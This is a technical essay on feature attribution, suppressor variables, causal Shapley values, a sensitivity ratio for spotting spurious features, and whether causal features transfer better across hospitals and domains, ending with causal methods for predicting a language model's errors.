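In an example from Wilming and colleagues, one input measures the outcome plus some noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and a second measures only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The second input is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first gives the outcome exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a medical version, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to detect unusual blood pressure.

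Correlational scores are wrong here in the opposite direction from the laterality marker case. The covariance of $x_2$ with the output, $x_1 - x_2$, is zero, so a correlational audit misses a feature that the model uses heavily. The gradient correctly gives it a weight of −1. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear classifier for the more general case where the two inputs have correlated noise. If the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the informative feature.

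Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give a suppressor a nonzero score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that a method is unfit for most purposes if it gives a nonzero score to a feature with no statistical association with the outcome. Gradients, permutation importance and SHAP all fail this standard. The paper also argues that a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender, doesn't necessarily show that a model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features.

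But such a model does use the attribute in the sense that matters for an audit, because changing that input alone would change its output. The paper's objection is stronger against someone who reads the score as a fact about the disease. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older patients.

Suppressors can also fail after a shift. Suppose the signal and the noise each have variance 1, and at the new hospital $x_2$ records noise from a different scanner, unrelated to the noise in $x_1$. The model's correlation with the outcome falls from 1 to 0.58, below the 0.71 from $x_1$ alone. The correlation between $x_2$ and the outcome is zero at both hospitals, so monitoring that correlation would not reveal the failure.

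### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a version of Shapley values that gives suppressors no credit. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored an instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

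If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, someone with a glucose level of 120 after eating 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast has about a 0.5% probability of diabetes. At the same glucose level after only 20 units, the probability is about 75%, because the smaller breakfast is less likely to explain the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which someone could misread as evidence that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

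Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider, such as glucose here, is a variable with two or more causes. Its causes may be unrelated in general but become correlated among cases with the same value of the collider.

Martin and Haufe avoid this bias by treating the feature of interest differently from the rest. For feature $X_j$ and a set $S$ of other features, the change in the expected outcome is

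$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)],$$

and the final score averages these changes with the usual Shapley weights. In words, one observes $X_j$ but sets the features in $S$. If someone sets the patient's glucose artificially, it no longer reflects breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate reveals nothing about diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets a score of zero. Setting every feature, including $X_j$, would go too far. Glucose would then also score zero, because raising a patient's glucose for a test doesn't give them diabetes.

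Martin and Haufe prove that their method always gives a score of zero to a feature with no causal path or common cause linking it to the outcome. They also built a synthetic example in which observational Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score for diabetes, while their method gave it a positive one. On real measurements of protein concentrations, their method removed some negative scores.

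The method requires the user to know the causal graph of the data and to assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Algorithms can recover the graph in special cases, such as linear relationships with noise that isn't normally distributed, but obtaining it generally takes expert knowledge. The calculation also requires two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features. Martin and Haufe don't apply the method to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

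Even with the right graph, the score describes the disease rather than the model, because its formula contains the outcome $Y$ and not the model's output. A developer who dropped breakfast because its score was zero would make the model more fragile. Suppose patients at a new clinic eat 100 units of carbohydrate at breakfast on average instead of 60, with the same standard deviation of 25, and a model flags patients whose probability of diabetes exceeds one half. If the model used glucose alone, it would flag 2% of healthy patients at the old clinic and 19% at the new one. If it also used breakfast, it would flag 0.7% at both.

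### Comparing a feature's effect across environments

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, try to identify unstable features without a causal graph. They measure how much a feature's effect on the output varies across data from several environments, such as different hospitals or time periods.

The auditor chooses one environment as a reference. For a case $x$ from another environment $e$, the auditor replaces the value of feature $j$ with a value $x'_j$ drawn from the reference environment, leaves the other features alone, and records how far the output moves. The average movement is the replacement effect,

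$$R_j(e) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_{-j}, x'_j) - f(x)\big|.$$

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is the variance of this effect across the environments, divided by the square of its mean:

$$\text{NSR}_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[R_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_e[R_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

This quantity is the squared coefficient of variation. The idea is that environments often differ in factors such as scanner calibration, which change the spurious features but not the causes of the outcome. Replacing a causal feature should then change the output by the same amount in every environment, making the ratio zero.

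For a linear model, the replacement effect is the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between a value from $e$ and a value from the reference. If the feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both, and its means differ by $a$, that distance is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-a^2/4} + a\,\mathrm{erf}(a/2),$$

where erf is the error function. This gives 1.13 for no shift, and about 1.40, 2.10 and 3.02 for shifts of 1, 2 and 3. The table applies these numbers to three environments besides the reference.

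| Shifts from the reference | Weight | Replacement effects | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.13, 1.13, 1.13 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.3 | 0.42, 0.63, 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −2 | 2.80, 4.20, 6.03 | 0.09 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −2 | 4.20, 4.20, 4.20 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same ratio because the weight cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method can detect a spurious feature even if the model gives it little weight. But it also means that the ratio can't distinguish a model with a weight of −0.3 from one with a weight of −2, and in the opening example only the second of these failed. For a linear model, an auditor could calculate the ratio from the features alone, without running the model. (If the weight is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.)

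The replacement effects do depend on the weight, so they measure how much the model relies on the feature. An auditor should report them next to the ratio, which measures how unevenly the feature moves between environments.

### When does the ratio identify spurious features?

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. The outcome must depend linearly on the causal features, and both this dependence and the distribution of the causal features must be the same in every environment. All the spurious features must shift together, by unequal distances from the reference. The model must also be linear and give every feature some weight.

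The method works mostly because of these assumptions. If causal features never shift and spurious ones always do, any test for a shift separates them. The assumptions fail if age affects the disease and one hospital has older patients than another. Age is then a causal feature that shifts, so it gets a positive ratio and looks spurious. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends checking first that the likely causes have stable averages.

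The paper also describes three conditions in which the ratio misses a spurious feature:

- With only one environment besides the reference, there is nothing to compare, so the ratio is always zero. It is also zero if all the shifts are the same size, even in opposite directions. In simulations with shifts of 1 and −1, the ratio separated the two kinds of feature barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.58. Changing the −1 to −0.4 raised this to 1.00.
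- When the shifts are small, the ratio shrinks with their fourth power, so halving them divides it by about 16.
- If a feature mixes causal and spurious information, the ratio can be far too small. The authors estimate that an even mixture keeps about a sixteenth of the purely spurious value.

The problem of equal shifts is easy to fix by repeating the calculation with each environment as the reference and keeping the largest ratio. With at least three environments that are not all alike, at least one reference is always at unequal distances from the other environments.

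A harder problem is that a shortcut can fail even when its own distribution stays the same. In the opening example, B has mean 0 and variance 1 at both hospitals, and only its correlation with A changes. Its replacement effect in a linear model is then the same at both, so B gets a ratio of zero and is classified as causal. The motivating example in *From Training to Deployment* may have the same problem. A hospital's model predicts readmission partly from the day of the week, and it fails at a partner hospital that handles weekend patients differently. Both hospitals admit patients on all seven days, so the distribution of days may hardly differ even though the relationship between day and readmission does.

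### A test on bike rentals

Vlontzos and colleagues tested the ratio on two years of hourly bike rental data, divided by month into five environments. Based on earlier work, they counted eight of the 12 features, such as temperature and hour, as causal and the other four, such as month and year, as proxies or trends. They then checked how many of the seven features whose scores looked most causal were among those eight.

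The best versions of the method had a precision of 0.75. A random ranking would average 0.67, because two thirds of the features are causal, so the method found about half a causal feature more than chance among the seven it selected. A Lasso regression scored 0.58, below chance. The paper describes the 0.75 as recovering six of the eight causal features, but six correct out of seven would give a precision of 0.86. It also reports that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly with four false negatives, but four false negatives would leave at most eight correct.

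The data also violate a condition of the theorem, because average temperature differed by 6.2 to 9.4°C between environments and temperature is one of the eight causal features. On a second dataset, about wine quality, the best precision was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for guessing.

Almost all the evidence for the ratio comes from simulations that satisfy its assumptions. Rankings from five kinds of model largely agreed in these simulations, and the authors take this as a sign that the method works for any model. But we would also expect the rankings to agree if the score mostly reflected how the data shift.

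### Do causal features transfer better?

The ratio and similar methods assume that a model is safer if it relies on causes of the outcome, because a cause should still predict the outcome when circumstances change. If a model includes every direct cause and a shift changes only the features, the relationship between those causes and the outcome stays the same, however large the shift.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to make two lists of features. The "causal" list contained only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. The longer "arguably causal" list also included plausible causes and features with effects in both directions.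 In the diabetes task, the causal list included education and past smoking. Obesity was only on the longer list, because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain.

They trained about 42,000 models on these lists and on all the available features, then tested them on new domains, such as other racial groups for diabetes. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy on both the original and the new domains, up to statistical error. The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in seven tasks, and causal features had a clear advantage in only one. In that task, hospital mortality, the causal model's accuracy dropped less because it predicted the majority outcome for everyone.

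The causal models were at a disadvantage because their feature lists were short. For hospital mortality, the conservative list had five features out of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the majority outcome. But the models that used longer lists didn't outperform those that used all the features either.

Five tasks included anti-causal features, which are caused by the outcome, as high blood pressure can be caused by diabetes. Used alone, these features predicted the outcome about as well as always choosing the majority outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. More surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

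Restricting a model to causes can exclude useful evidence. Opacities on a chest X-ray, for example, are an effect of pneumonia, so a model that could use only causes of pneumonia would have to ignore them.

### Were the features really causal?

A short reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), questions how Nastl and Hardt classified the features. In the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models, it finds that many features Nastl and Hardt had called causal had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many non-causal features were stable. In the income dataset, for example, the unstable "causal" features included place of birth and race. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome.

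Mislabelling probably can't explain the whole result. Nastl and Hardt also tried removing causal features and adding other features, one at a time, and tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. No subset clearly beat the full set, except for a few in one task about predicting students' answers. Five hundred is a tiny fraction of the possible subsets when a dataset has thousands of features, but for the smaller datasets the finding suggests that no relabelling would have changed the outcome much.

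Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome in which a causal feature $x$ keeps its effect and other features $r$ change theirs:

$$y = a\,x + s\,(b \cdot r) + \text{noise}.$$

In training, $s = 1$. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better, and when $s$ became −1, the model with only $x$ did better.

If $x$ and $r$ are independent and $b \cdot r$ has variance $v$, the model with all the features has an extra squared error of $(1-s)^2 v$, and the model with only $x$ has $s^2 v$. The advantage therefore switches at $s = 1/2$.

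| Strength of the other features after the shift, $s$ | Extra error with all features | Extra error with $x$ only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $v$ |
| 0.75 | $0.06v$ | $0.56v$ |
| 0.5 | $0.25v$ | $0.25v$ |
| 0 | $v$ | 0 |
| −1 | $4v$ | $v$ |

An unstable feature therefore has to lose half its strength before dropping it improves predictions. This would explain why full models usually perform better when shifts are mild but can perform much worse when a relationship reverses. The simulation supports a claim about stability more than one about causes, because $r$ helps produce $y$ in the formula even though the reply calls it non-causal.

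The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with causal theory and show that common tabular datasets are unlikely to meet its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues say much the same about the datasets they examined.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *When Shift Happens*: extra features can stand in for hidden causes. For instance, state policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy isn't recorded, the relationship between income and food stamps appears to change from state to state. A feature that reveals something about the policy can then help predict the outcome, even if it has no effect on that outcome.

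In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with $x$ within every environment but fell with $x$ in a regression on the pooled data. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments. On real data from the benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the tree-based method XGBoost averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. For three of the other four methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set.

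An auditor therefore can't assume that every non-causal feature will fail after a shift. In the study by Zech and colleagues, relying on the emergency department's scanner was dangerous because the scanner's relationship with pneumonia changed from one hospital to another. A non-causal feature with a stable relationship to pneumonia could have helped the model predict it.

### Using labelled cases from the new hospital

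A few labelled cases from the new hospital can supply some of the missing information about how the features relate to the outcome after the shift. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how many cases a developer needs in order to benefit from causal knowledge.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms. The developer knows that one symptom looks different in the new population because of skin tone, but doesn't know whether another symptom has changed. One candidate model uses only the causes, and another also uses the symptom that may have changed. If that symptom hasn't changed, the second model should predict better.

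For linear models, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of labelled cases needed to choose between such candidates grows as $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors in the new population. This assumes plenty of training data and a careful way of combining the candidates. Picking the model with the lowest error on the new cases may require a number that grows as $1/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.01 would require about 100 cases with the first approach and 10,000 with the second. They also prove that no method can improve on the $1/\Delta$ rate.

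Causal knowledge helps most after a large shift, because large shifts tend to produce large differences between the candidates. After a small shift, the developer may not have enough cases to tell the candidates apart, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

With labelled cases, an auditor can also test a specific feature in an existing model. The simplest way is to subtract the model's output from the true outcome and regress the difference on the features. In the opening example, the model A − 2B has a sensitivity to B of −2 whether the outcome is A or A − 2B, but the regression gives B a coefficient of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the model wrongly ignores B, the coefficient is −2. This test has the usual limits of regression adjustment, and the output must be on the same scale as the outcome.

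### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Causal measures have done better at the narrower task of predicting which of a model's answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied this mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits.

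They first used interventions on ordinary prompts to find the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For a new prompt, they copied that part of the activations into the model's runs on other prompts and checked whether the output changed to match. If it did, the model was probably solving the new problem in the usual way, so they predicted a correct answer.

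They compared the causal method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. On ordinary price questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the causal method 0.91. Changing the currency symbol lowered the probe's AUC to 0.63, but the causal method's only to 0.86. Across ten such shifts, which also included typos, rephrased questions and other languages, the causal method did best on eight.

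This is good evidence that knowing what a model uses can help predict its failures after a shift, and that a correlation learned before the shift may not. But the shifts changed only details that should not have mattered, so the correct way to solve each problem stayed the same. A shortcut fails for a different reason. A pneumonia model could process a laterality marker at a new hospital exactly as in training and still be wrong, because the marker is no longer correlated with the disease there.

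Even in these experiments, Huang and colleagues found parts of the early layers that strongly affected the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these early steps easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.
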